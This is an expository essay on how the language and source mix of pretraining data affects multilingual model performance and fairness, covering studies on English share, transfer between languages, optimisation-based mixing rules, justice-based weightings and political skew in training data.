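### Holding the other languages' text fixed

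In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters on English and 29 other languages. They raised the share of English step by step and divided the rest of the data among the other languages using a sampling temperature of T = 3.3.

In one set of runs, the total stayed at 100 billion tokens, so more English left less text in the other languages. At 40% English, for example, Swahili had 672 million tokens, down from 1.1 billion with no English. The average loss on the other languages stayed fairly steady up to that point, even though they had 40% less text by then, but it rose once English reached about 50%.

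In the other set of runs, the non-English languages always had about 90 billion tokens, and English was added to that. The largest run had 134 billion tokens of English, or 60% of the total, and the model did no worse in the other languages. The pattern was the same at both model sizes. The harm in the first set therefore seems to come from the other languages losing text, not from the presence of English.

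A corpus that is 60% English can serve Swahili speakers as well as one that is 40% English if it contains as much Swahili, even though it may look less fair. Training on the extra English takes more computing, and the largest run was about two and a half times as long as a run on the 90 billion tokens alone would have been. For a developer with a fixed budget, the first set of runs is the better guide, and in those runs a large enough English share worsened results in other languages. The results are also weighted averages over 29 languages, which could hide a loss in a small one such as Haitian Creole.

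### From 25 languages to 400

Foroutan and colleagues then varied the number of languages. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, always with 40 billion in English, and divided the rest among the 25, 50, 100, 200 or 400 other languages with the most text in FineWeb-2, a multilingual web corpus. They did this once with proportional sampling and once with T = 3.3. The table shows the English loss (lower is better) and the average English score on a set of tests (higher is better).

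| Number of languages | English loss, proportional | English loss, T = 3.3 | English test score, proportional | English test score, T = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 | 50.1% | 43.2% |
| 50 | 2.678 | 2.681 | 49.4% | 43.8% |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 | 49.3% | 43.8% |
| 200 | 2.680 | 2.696 | 49.1% | 42.4% |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 | 49.6% | 42.1% |

With proportional sampling, models performed as well in English when trained with 400 other languages as with 25, and their performance in the other languages already in the mix also stayed about the same. Foroutan and colleagues conclude that there is no significant curse of multilinguality at this scale, and advise developers not to limit the number of languages arbitrarily.

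However, the added languages received very little data. In the proportional run with 400 languages, the 25 largest accounted for 55 of the 60 billion non-English tokens. The 300 smallest shared about 0.1 billion, or roughly 330,000 tokens each, which is a few novels' worth. Adding so little data unsurprisingly did no harm to the other languages, but it also can't have helped speakers of those 300 languages much.

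The runs at T = 3.3 are a better test of how adding small languages in meaningful amounts affects the others, because the 300 smallest languages got about 55 million tokens each. Going from 25 languages to 400 raised the loss on English by 0.032, or about 3% in perplexity. The loss on the other large languages rose by up to about 0.1, or roughly 10% in perplexity. Part of the increase came from having less text in the existing languages, since it was smaller in runs where they kept all their tokens.

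Foroutan and colleagues attribute the remaining harm to poor data quality. Text in the smallest languages is often noisy, and a high sampling temperature gives that noise more weight. They think cleaning the text would help more than adjusting each language's share.

The English test scores are harder to explain. They were between five and eight points lower under T = 3.3 in every row, although English had the same 40 billion tokens throughout. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that English benefits from related languages such as German and French, which get more text under proportional sampling. But that should also make the English loss lower under proportional sampling, and with 25 languages it was slightly lower at T = 3.3. Noise from tiny languages can't be the reason either, because the gap was already there with only the 25 largest. On one test, in which the model picks the right ending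 for a short story, the score was 75.1% under proportional sampling and 63.6% at T = 3.3. Something about the mix or the training runs produced this difference, and the benefit from related languages accounts for only part of it.

The scores are also a coarse measure for models this small. On a multilingual version of MMLU, the exam-style test, the models scored from about 27% to 31% in English, and guessing would give 25%. The test won't reveal much about damage to Tamil when the models barely beat chance in English.

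### What it takes to add languages

Longpre and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, with models from 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They measured how much each of 38 languages helps or hinders each of the others. For a pair such as English and Hindi, they first trained a model only on Hindi for 42 billion tokens and noted its loss. They then trained a second model on half Hindi and half English, and counted the tokens it needed to reach the same loss on Hindi. The transfer score is

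score = 2 − (tokens the bilingual model needed) / (tokens the Hindi model needed).

If the English text made no difference, the bilingual model would need 84 billion tokens, half of them Hindi, and the score would be 0. The score would be 0.5 if the model needed only 63 billion tokens, and −0.5 if it needed 105 billion. Longpre and colleagues measured the score directly for some language pairs and estimated it for the rest from experiments that used less compute. These experiments predicted the measured scores well.

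On average, languages slightly hindered each other, but less so when they shared a script, with an average score of −0.23 compared with −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Sharing a language family also helped. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Urdu and Pashto had markedly negative scores with every other language in the study.

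Chung and colleagues, however, cite an earlier 2022 study of 22 languages in which English was one of only four whose inclusion made the model worse at the others overall. The two studies measured different things, so English may help a model predict text in another language without helping it as much with tasks in that language.

Training on one language often improves a model's performance in another, but not the other way around. Pairs such as French and Spanish helped each other about equally, but across all pairs, how much language A helped B was almost unrelated to how much B helped A (a correlation of −0.11). English, in particular, helps other languages more than they help it. When Longpre and colleagues compared single-language models with models trained on a UniMax mix of hundreds of languages, the mixed models needed more compute to reach the same loss, and the increase was largest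 for English. English speakers therefore have the most to lose from a shared model, though they also start with by far the most text.

The cost shrinks as models grow. Longpre and colleagues trained models on 4 to 50 languages in equal shares and compared each language's loss with that of a single-language model of the same size. The penalty rose with the number of languages and fell with more parameters or more training, and parameters made the bigger difference. They summarised the results in a formula for the loss on one language,

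L = L_∞ + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / D^β,

where K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens in that language. L_∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the runs. The middle term is the cost of limited capacity. Because its exponent on K is positive, that cost rises with each added language, by a factor of about 1.5 between 1 language and 50. The last term is the cost of limited text, which falls by about 14% over the same range, because the languages teach the model some things in common.

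Longpre and colleagues derived a rule for adding languages without making the model worse at the existing ones. Under this rule, serving four times as many languages requires a model 1.4 times as large, trained on 2.74 times as many tokens. Each language then needs 32% less text, since 2.74/4 is about 0.68. Training compute grows with the product of model size and token count, so it rises to about 3.8 times the original.

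So the curse is real, but developers who can expand their computing budgets can offset it. If they can't, adding new languages will make the model somewhat worse at every existing one. Training one shared model also saves little computing. By the same rule, four separate models, each trained on a quarter of the languages, would take four times the original computing, compared with 3.8 times for the shared model.

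The rule doesn't account for repeating data, which is the main obstacle for small languages. Suppose each language had 50 billion tokens before the expansion and needs 34 billion after it. The corpus that Longpre and colleagues used has 2.8 trillion tokens of English but only 770 million of Swahili, so the model would have to repeat the Swahili text more than 40 times. More compute makes it possible to train a larger model, but it doesn't increase the amount of Swahili text available.

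Text in another language can partly make up for the shortage. *Mix, Don't Tune* simulated a scarce language by limiting the amount of Arabic, and found that adding English improved the model's Arabic more than carefully adjusting the training settings did. In such a case, a smaller share for the scarce language can leave its speakers better off, because English replaces repeated text from which the model would learn little more.

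### The mix chosen for Apertus

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), the Swiss developers of Apertus, report in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* that they set aside about 40% of the pretraining data for languages other than English, a much larger share than most developers do. Within that share, they kept all 1,811 languages of FineWeb-2 at their "natural frequency", in proportion to how much text each has on the web, without raising the sampling temperature to give smaller languages more weight. This choice fits the results of Foroutan and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Apertus.

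To keep those proportions, the team discarded text at random from languages that had too little to filter for quality. For 20 languages with plenty of text, it used a quality filter and kept the best third of the pages. Using all the text from the other languages would have tripled their shares relative to the 20, so the team kept a random third. In the last two stages of pretraining, it kept the best tenth for the 20 languages and a random tenth for the rest.

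The data contained the better German pages but an arbitrary selection of Yoruba pages from a much smaller stock. Using all the text in the smallest languages would have taken almost nothing from the others. In the proportional mix that Foroutan and colleagues drew from the same corpus, the languages ranked 101st to 400th made up about 0.17% of the non-English tokens. Tripling their share would have reduced the other languages' share by about a third of a percentage point.

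The 40% share also varied during training. By the team's counts, non-English web text was about 41% of the data prepared for the first stage and 34% for the fourth, when the team wanted more educational pages, mathematics and code.

*Marco-MoE* (2026) describes nearly the opposite choice. Its developers trained on English and 28 other languages, and gave more weight to those with a medium amount of text. They added nine of the languages, including Bengali, Urdu and Nepali, only after 4.1 trillion of the 5.1 trillion training tokens, and reduced the weight of English to make room for them.

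Adding a language later in training does not necessarily put it at a disadvantage. Foroutan and colleagues trained some models on English or a few large languages first and added the others later. These models ended with about the same loss on the other languages as models trained on all of them from the start. English did better when it came first, but only because it got more tokens in total. For Bengali speakers, then, the amount of Bengali the model sees should matter more than when it is introduced. Marco-MoE covers the languages of far fewer people than Apertus does, but it may better serve some of those it covers.

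### Why equal tokens don't give equal performance

A developer who gave every language the same number of fresh tokens would still get a model that worked better in some languages than in others. One cause is transfer between languages. Training on Swedish also improves a model's Norwegian, because the two languages are closely related and use the same alphabet. A language with no close relatives in the corpus benefits much less from transfer and would need more text of its own to reach the same standard.

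Foroutan and colleagues found that the choice of larger language to train alongside a smaller one matters most when the smaller language's own text is scarce. They trained models on a group of mostly Slavic languages alongside a large amount of English, Russian or both. English and Russian were equally useful until they took up more than half of the mix. Beyond that point, when little text in the smaller languages was left, Russian was slightly better. Combining the two gave the best results overall.

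Tokens also hold more meaning in some languages than in others. The tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, usually has whole words for languages that were common in the text used to build it and only fragments for the rest. Suppose the same sentence takes 20 tokens in English and 40 in Amharic. A billion tokens of Amharic would then contain half as many sentences as a billion tokens of English. For users, a document in Amharic would take up twice as much of the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once) as the same document in English, and would cost twice as much where companies charge by the token.

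The Apertus team compared four existing tokenisers on 55 languages. It used the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, to summarise how unevenly the number of tokens needed for the same text varied across languages. It chose the tokeniser with the lowest inequality, which was also at least as efficient as the others.

Counting something other than tokens doesn't remove the problem. Conneau and colleagues measured each language's size in sentences, Foroutan and colleagues in words, and Chung and colleagues in characters. Words are hard to count in Thai or Japanese, which don't put spaces between them. A Chinese character usually carries more meaning than an English letter, so equal numbers of characters would give Chinese much more content than English.

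The same difficulty affects any check on whether performance is equal across languages. The usual loss is an average per token, so a language split into short, predictable fragments can have a low loss even if the model understands it badly. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* adjusts for this by subtracting the loss a simple model would get by predicting from token frequencies alone. Longpre and colleagues use a loss designed not to depend on the vocabulary. These corrections make comparisons fairer, but a model that predicts a language's web pages well may still not be useful to its speakers.

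Finally, a billion tokens labelled as one language may contain much less of it. Chung and colleagues cite an audit of one version of mC4 in which only 40% of the documents labelled as Marathi were well-formed Marathi. Half were in other languages, and the remaining tenth were not language at all. When the team kept only documents whose language was detected with at least 95% confidence, it lost 5% of the corpus's characters overall but 86% of the Welsh documents and 85% of the Sindhi ones. A billion tokens of the unfiltered Marathi data might have included only about 400 million tokens of real Marathi.

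## Can an optimisation rule decide the shares?

Since equal numbers of tokens don't make a model equally good in every language, a developer might choose the shares by their results instead. They could train models on many mixes, measure each model's loss for every group, and keep the mix with the best losses. Chen and colleagues write the general form as a search for the weights

w* = the w that minimises L_val(θ(w)),

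where θ(w) is the model that training on the weights w produces, and L_val is its loss on validation text, which the developer holds back from training.

When there are several groups, someone has to decide how to combine their losses into the single number L_val. Different choices can lead to very different mixes.

### One unit of data, two groups

Suppose group A makes up 90% of a model's users and group B makes up 10%, and each writes in its own variety of a language. The developer can train on one unit of data, with a share a in A's variety and the remaining share b in B's. The losses are

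L_A = a^(−1/2) and L_B = 2b^(−1/2).

Each group's loss falls as its share grows, but by less and less. For the same amount of data, B's loss is twice A's, perhaps because B's variety is harder to predict. For simplicity, we assume that neither group's data reduces the other's loss.

Proportional sampling sets b at 10%, which gives A a loss of 1.05 and B a loss of 6.32. Moving one percentage point of the data from A to B would lower B's loss by 0.294 and raise A's by 0.006. The average loss per person would fall even though A has nine times as many people, because B's weighted decrease (0.1 × 0.294) is more than five times A's weighted increase (0.9 × 0.006).

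To find the best split, let v_A and v_B be the importance of each group's loss. The weighted sum v_A L_A + v_B L_B is lowest when moving a little more data would help one group exactly as much as it hurt the other, after weighting:

v_A × ½a^(−3/2) = v_B × b^(−3/2), so b/a = (2v_B/v_A)^(2/3).

If the developer minimises the average loss per person, v_A is 0.9 and v_B is 0.1. Then b/a is 0.367, and B gets 0.367/1.367, or about 27% of the data. If the developer minimises the unweighted sum of the two losses, v_A and v_B are equal, b/a is 1.587, and B gets about 61%. To minimise the larger of the two losses, the developer moves data to B until the losses are equal. This happens when b = 4a, so B gets 80%.

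| Rule | B's share | A's loss | B's loss | Average loss per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional sampling | 10% | 1.05 | 6.32 | 1.58 |
| Lowest average per person | 27% | 1.17 | 3.86 | 1.44 |
| Lowest sum of the groups' losses | 61% | 1.61 | 2.55 | 1.70 |
| Lowest worse loss | 80% | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.24 |

The data and the loss curves are the same in every row. Only the view of what counts as a good result differs.

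### From objectives to theories of justice

Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, connect rules like these to theories of distributive justice, which concern how a society should divide benefits and burdens. They compared finished models, but their analysis also applies to data mixes.

Utilitarians want the greatest total benefit, with everyone's benefit counting equally, so they would choose 27%. The plain sum counts groups equally, so one member of B counts as much as nine members of A. That suits someone who thinks a language community has its own claim, whatever its size. Choudhury and Deshpande also call an unweighted average over languages utilitarian, but it counts languages equally rather than people.

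The 80% split puts the worst-off first, an idea they take from the philosopher John Rawls. They show how much this can matter using published scores for labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on. XLM-R had a higher average across languages than another model, MMTE (72.6 against 72.3), but its lowest score in any language was 15.9, compared with 43.1 for MMTE.

Putting the worst-off first can raise the average loss across users considerably. In the example, going from 61% to 80% lowers B's loss by 0.32 but raises A's by 0.63, and A has nine times as many people. Choudhury and Deshpande offer a defence that even a utilitarian could accept. If the developer has no idea who will use the model, putting the worst-off first is the cautious choice, because it does best under the least favourable mix of users.

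But developers usually know something about their users. If they know that B makes up between 10% and 30% of them, the same cautious reasoning gives B about 47% of the data.

Helping the worst-off is also different from wanting equality for its own sake. If the developer threw away half the data and trained on 0.1 units for A and 0.4 for B, both losses would be 3.16, and both groups would be worse off than under the 80% split.

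Under other theories, whether a gap is acceptable depends on its cause. Choudhury and Deshpande describe a view on which a gap between languages is acceptable if it reflects the work people have put into building resources, but not if it comes from luck, such as a language having no close relatives among the larger ones. We can't tell from the loss figures alone which of these caused a gap.

Developers can also compromise between counting people equally and counting groups equally. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2021) weights a language with n speakers by n^k. At k = 1 every speaker counts equally, and at k = 0 every language does. In the two-group example, k = 0.5 gives group B 43% of the total weight. The formula sets how much each language's results matter, not its share of the data, although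 it looks like temperature sampling.

Blasi and colleagues found that which languages most needed better technology depended on k. Counting speakers gave priority to Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish. Intermediate values of k gave priority to large but poorly served languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba, and values near zero gave priority to languages of small communities, such as North Sami and Warlpiri.

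### What a group gains from its own data

In practice, one group's data often helps another. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model the error for group g as

error_g ≈ s_g × n_g^(−p) + t_g × n^(−q) + d_g,

where n_g is the amount of data from the group and n is the total from all groups. The first term covers what a model can learn only from the group's own data, and the second covers what it can learn from anyone's. The last term, d_g, is error that more data won't remove.

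If the total is fixed, changing the shares affects only the first term. Rolf and colleagues prove that, when p is the same for every group, the lowest average error per person comes from giving each group a share proportional to

(population share × s_g)^(1/(p+1)).

With p = ½, this reproduces the 27% in the example. If B's text were no harder to learn than A's, B would still get 19%, almost twice its share of the population. Under this model, a developer who cares only about the average has reason to over-represent a small group even when its text is no harder to learn, because the first data from any group improves performance on that group the most.

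Rolf and colleagues tested the formula on five datasets, using classifiers rather than language models. In one, the classifier had to tell whether the subject of a picture travels by air or by land. The training pictures showed either animals or vehicles, and overall error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of them. Between those extremes, overall error changed little, but the errors for animals and vehicles could change considerably. A developer could therefore make such a classifier much more accurate for one group with little effect on overall error.

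A group's own data mattered more in some cases than in others. Error on animals depended almost entirely on the number of animal pictures, while for ratings of history and fantasy books, the total number of reviews mattered more. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) likewise finds that a group's share of the data is crucial in some cases and irrelevant in others. It proposes predicting whether the share will matter from how separable the groups are in a model's internal representations, and warns that people could misuse such predictions to avoid investing in data for marginalised groups.

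Such formulas are hard to fit reliably. Rolf and colleagues fitted theirs to a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews per genre, then used it to choose the shares for larger datasets. On average, those shares gave a lower error for the worse-served genre than equal or population shares did, and overall error was no higher. But across ten repetitions, the recommended share for one genre in a set of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

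### Raising the weight of whatever lags

In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) used a worst-case approach to choose pretraining weights. They first trained a small reference model on a corpus with its existing weights. They then trained a second model of the same size, raising a source's weight when the model's loss on that source was higher than the reference model's. They used the average weights from this second run to train a much larger model.

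In symbols, the second model's parameters θ minimise the largest possible value of

w_1[L_1(θ) − L_1(ref)] + … + w_n[L_n(θ) − L_n(ref)],

and that value is largest when all the weight is on the source with the biggest gap. Subtracting the reference loss matters because some text is unpredictable however long a model trains on it. A rule that looked only at raw loss would keep spending data on random strings. In their tests, raw loss alone did give worse results.

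They used The Pile, a corpus with 22 sources, and compared the new weights with its default ones. The small models had 280 million parameters and the large one 8 billion. The share of Pile-CC, the corpus's filtered web text, rose from 11% to 61%, while the share of arXiv papers fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. With the new weights, the large model's average accuracy on five tasks, mostly question answering, was 6.5 percentage points higher, and it matched the baseline's final accuracy in 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000.

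The large model also had a lower loss on all 22 sources, including those whose share had fallen. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable text needs few examples, and that varied text helps with everything else. So groups don't always compete as they do in the two-group example. When a new mix improves every group's results, choosing it doesn't require a theory of justice.

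*TiKMiX* (2025) makes this a requirement. It adjusts the mix during training to favour even gains across tasks, and rules out any mix expected to help some task less than the previous mix did. This keeps every group from losing out, but it also preserves whatever advantages the previous mix gave. In the two-group example, a developer who started from proportional sampling and refused to make anyone worse off could never raise B's share above 10%.

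Xie and colleagues say that worst-case methods can help minority groups, but they tested sources of text rather than groups of people. The method may also miss the people a corpus neglects. If the reference model learned little about a dialect because it saw little of it, the second model can easily match it on that dialect, and the dialect will not appear to lag. The weights also depend on the set-up. When they used small models with 1 billion parameters, the biggest increase went to OpenWebText, another collection of web pages, instead of Pile-CC.

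Fan, Glarou and Jaggi (2025), in *GRAPE*, drop the reference model and measure progress directly. Their method keeps two sets of weights, one for the sources of training text and one for the tasks or languages the model should do well on. At regular intervals, it estimates each target's rate of improvement,

(loss before − loss after) / loss before,

and raises the weight of the slowest. It then gives more weight to the sources whose text would help those targets most.

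They trained models with 700 million parameters on a corpus divided into 20 topics, and tested them on six sets of science and reasoning questions. GRAPE averaged 49.6% accuracy, compared with 48.1% for equal shares and 48.7% for DoGE, which gives every target the same weight. GRAPE beat equal shares on all six sets, though by only 0.01 points on one, and DoGE beat equal shares on three.

In another experiment, the training text was in six languages, including English, Russian and Italian, and the targets were eight others, including Turkish, Polish and Danish. GRAPE gave a lower loss on all eight than either equal shares or DoGE.

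However, the task that is worst off may not be the one improving slowest. If A's loss falls from 1 to 0.9 and B's from 6 to 5.4, both improve by 10%, so the method does not favour B. Fan and colleagues also tried measuring progress by the absolute drop in loss. This changed which tasks counted as slow and shifted priority towards easier ones.

### Adding up losses across languages

*XDoGE* (Lacunza, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues, 2025) adapts DoGE to choose shares for English, Spanish, Portuguese, Catalan, Galician and Basque. It splits each language's text into Wikipedia and web pages, which gives 12 sources, and looks for the weights that minimise the plain sum of their losses. While a small model trains, a source gains weight if learning from it also lowers the loss on the others.

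This process sometimes reduced a source's weight to almost nothing, and the model then trained on too little of that source for the weight to recover. Lacunza and colleagues therefore set a minimum share of 2% for each source. With a small model of 500 million parameters, Basque's share was 44.5% without this floor and 16.4% with it. The floor, which they added partly for fairness, thus removed most of the process's effect on the share of Basque, the language least like the others.

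The resulting weights made little difference on average. When Lacunza and colleagues trained models from scratch, the weights didn't reliably beat equal shares. They then continued training a 7-billion-parameter model, once with the new weights and once in proportion to the available text. The average test score across the six languages was 47.7 with the new weights and 47.5 with the proportional ones, but the difference varied by language.

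| Language | Proportional to text | XDoGE weights | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 48.7 | 50.5 | +1.8 |
| Catalan | 53.4 | 54.8 | +1.4 |
| Basque | 41.0 | 41.4 | +0.4 |
| Galician | 34.6 | 34.3 | −0.4 |
| English | 53.1 | 52.1 | −1.0 |
| Portuguese | 54.0 | 52.9 | −1.1 |

Lacunza and colleagues doubt that adjusting the shares alone can make a model excel in every language. When results from small models support several different mixes, they advise choosing the one that best suits the intended use, so the developer still has to decide.

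Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyLaw*, leave a place in the formula for that decision. They minimise

v_1 L_1 + v_2 L_2 + … + v_K L_K,

where L_j is the predicted loss in language j and v_j is its importance. To predict the losses, they first estimate how much each language helps with each other one. They use the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages what a player adds to every possible team. Here the players are languages, and what they add is a reduction in loss. Computing it exactly for ten languages would take 1,023 training runs, so they approximate it from a single run of a small model. They then fit a formula that predicts each loss from the model's size, the amount of data and the mix.

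They tried two sets of importance weights. The first adds up the losses. The second divides each language's loss by the loss of a model trained only on that language, so that harder-to-predict languages don't dominate the total. The table gives the best mix under each, in percent.

| Language | Plain sum | Adjusted for difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| English | 26.0 | 18.1 |
| Chinese | 20.2 | 19.7 |
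| German | 13.5 | 15.4 |
| Japanese | 13.4 | 9.3 |
| Korean | 10.3 | 9.6 |
| Croatian | 6.8 | 12.0 |
| Finnish | 5.3 | 10.3 |
| Malay | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| French | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Spanish | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The adjustment nearly doubles the shares of Finnish and Croatian and cuts English's by almost a third. To test the mixes, Cao and colleagues trained models with 243 million parameters on 100 billion tokens. Both mixes beat every alternative they tried, including equal shares, Common Crawl's proportions and a mix based on ATLAS. Total loss with each was about 1.4% lower than with equal shares, a small gain compared with how far the shares moved.

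They also looked for the mix with the highest average score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, across English, French, Spanish, German and Croatian. The best mix was 95.7% English, 4% Croatian and 0.1% each of the others. Its average accuracy was 35.6%, compared with 34.3% for equal shares. Optimising an average over five languages can therefore produce a corpus with almost no text in three of them.

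### What the rule takes as given

The result depends on how the developer divides people or text into groups. In the two-group example, the plain sum gives B 61%. If the developer lists A as two groups that write in the same variety, A's loss enters the sum twice and B's share falls to 50%. If the developer lists A as nine groups, each the size of B, B's share falls to 27%, the same as when people are counted. XDoGE also depends on the grouping, since each language counts twice only because it has two sources.

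Counting A several times doesn't affect the worst-off rule, but merging groups does. DoReMi treats all the writing in Pile-CC as one source, so the average loss there can be low even when the loss on a dialect is high. Finer groups would help up to a point, but Xie and colleagues warn that with very small groups, a worst-case rule can put all its weight on a few of the worst examples. Someone also has to choose the categories, just as in balancing by gender or politics.

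Losses may also not be comparable between groups. The tokeniser affects them, and the choice of scale affects the resulting shares. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the two always rank models in the same order for a single group. But if the developer in the example minimised average perplexity per person instead of average loss, B's share would rise from 27% to 49%.

The worst-off rule gives B 80% of the data on both scales. B's share falls if the developer instead compares each group's loss with the lowest loss it could reach with all the data, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. Minimising the larger shortfall then gives B 60% if the developer measures the shortfall by subtraction and 50% if by division. Each of these adjustments affects how much of B's disadvantage counts as a reason to help. Blasi and colleagues, who also divide each score by the best attainable one, caution that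 real usefulness may not rise in proportion to such scores.

The validation text can also have the same gaps as the corpus. Cao and colleagues and Lacunza and colleagues both took their validation text from the collections they trained on. If a collection's Marathi is mostly mislabelled text in other languages, a model scores better under the rule by predicting that mislabelled text. A group with no validation text has no effect on the result. If B makes up 10% of users but only 1% of the validation text, minimising the average loss over that text gives B 7% of the training data instead of 27%.

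The best share for one group depends on what else is in the mix. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (Mao and Du, 2026) reanalysed runs of 512 tiny models trained on different mixes of 17 sources, and found that several sources that looked weak on their own were useful when combined with web text. Chen and colleagues list limited transfer as a general problem with these methods, because weights that work for one set of sources, objective, model or validation set may not work for another. So nobody can calculate a fair share for Basque once and reuse it in every corpus.

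### Every mix implies a weighting

These objections are serious, but most also apply to developers who set the shares by hand. Choudhury and Deshpande show that, under conditions the two-group example meets, any option that can't be improved for one group without harming another is the best option for some set of importance weights. Proportional sampling is such an option. Working backwards from the formula for b/a shows that it is the best split only if a loss to a member of B matters one sixth as much as the same loss to a member of A. Few developers would openly defend that figure, and someone who samples in proportion may never notice that they have chosen it.

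Stating an objective explicitly lets others dispute such choices. For example, the Olmo 3 team chose the mix with the best predicted average over its test tasks, and no count of users supports or contradicts the weighting this gave each task. Choudhury and Deshpande ask researchers to state which principle of fairness they follow, and suggest ranking models by their score in their worst language as well as by their average score. Developers of training data could similarly report the mix that each of several rules produces.

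A developer who states the objective also needs to state the groups, the scale and the validation text, because any of these can change the result as much as the choice between theories of justice. The rules can still be useful when they disagree on the exact share. In the example, counting people equally, counting groups equally and putting the worst-off first all give B at least 27%. A developer could use any of them to justify raising B's share from 10% to 27%, and would need to choose between them only to raise it further.

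## Does the pretraining mix still matter after later training?

Almost everyone uses assistants that have gone through post-training rather than base models, so one could object that fairness is a property of the finished system, and that a lopsided corpus harms no user if the developer corrects its effects later. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that developers should treat pretraining and post-training as one process and choose data by the final result.

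The objection seems right that fairness to users depends on how the assistant behaves, though writers who never agreed to the use of their text have a complaint however well it behaves. Even for users, a skewed corpus is harmless only if post-training can remove the skew and the developer notices it and tries to remove it.

### Political opinions before and after

Political opinions are a useful test because researchers can measure them both in the data and in the model. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied three open models, Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, which they chose because their pretraining corpora don't overlap. They drew 500,000 documents at random from Olmo 3's main corpus and 200,000 from most of the other datasets, leaving out code and mathematics, and then removed non-English text. Two mid-sized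 language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Olmo 3, second stage of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon2, pretraining (RefinedWeb) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, pretraining (The Pile) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
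| Olmo 3, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3, pairs of better and worse answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The labels are imperfect. On American news articles that people had rated, the classifier identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger. It also gave a political label to 14% of the neutral articles. About 94% of the documents in Olmo 3's main corpus were labeled neutral, so even a much lower error rate on neutral documents could account for much of the roughly 6% labeled political. A cruder check, which counted articles from news outlets with known leanings, found an imbalance in the same direction in three of the four pretraining corpora.

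Ceron and colleagues measured the models' opinions using 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. One statement is that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. They reworded each statement, combined each version with 12 instructions and sampled 30 answers each time, which gave 2,160 answers per statement. They averaged the answers into a score from −1 (always against) to 1 (always in favour) on each of eight issues, such as welfare, migration and the environment.

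They scored the training data on the same issues. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the data's score is

(S − O) / (S + O),

so 75 documents in favour and 25 against give 0.5. Across the eight issues, the scores of the data and the models had an average correlation of 0.88. For Olmo 3, the correlation was 0.91 between the base model and its second-stage pretraining data, and 0.96 between the fine-tuned model and the example answers used to fine-tune it.

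These correlations are high, but each is based on only eight points. The 95% intervals for the two Olmo 3 figures are 0.59 to 0.98 and 0.80 to 0.99, so the increase may be due to chance. Pythia's correlation, 0.66, was not statistically significant, partly because the model gave so many invalid answers. The pretraining corpora also have an average correlation of 0.96 with each other, so Falcon2's answers would probably match Olmo 3's corpus almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say they haven't shown that changing the data would change the model. They also studied only English text, reduced politics to one left–right axis, and could follow only Olmo 3 through post-training.

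Post-training did not correct the skew in Olmo 3. The model leaned the same way on every issue at every stage. But its post-training data was skewed in the same direction as its pretraining data, and more strongly, so this is weak evidence about whether post-training could have corrected the skew. Ceron and colleagues cite earlier work in which deliberate training made models slightly less left-leaning.

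*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers stronger evidence that data changes a model's opinions. It argues that governments can influence models by controlling the media that end up in training data. The researchers continued the pretraining of Llama-2-13b, an open model from Meta, on news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model's answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's answers in nearly 80% of comparisons, compared with about 50% if the extra training had no effect.

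Ordinary corpora already contain such text. Waight and colleagues matched 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus, to state-coordinated media. Among those that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. The overall share can be higher in small languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) finds that state media make up 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur.

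They also asked commercial models the same questions about China in Chinese and in English. Nine blinded annotators rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. These models had all been post-trained, which evidently had not removed the difference. This part of the evidence is only correlational, since post-training in Chinese could itself have contributed to the gap. If a few thousand documents can shift a model's opinions, a similar number could presumably shift them back.

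### Which stage leaves the deeper mark?

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by swapping instruction datasets between two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They fine-tuned each model on both its own dataset and the other's, using three random seeds, and tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which a number mentioned in passing pulls the answer towards it.

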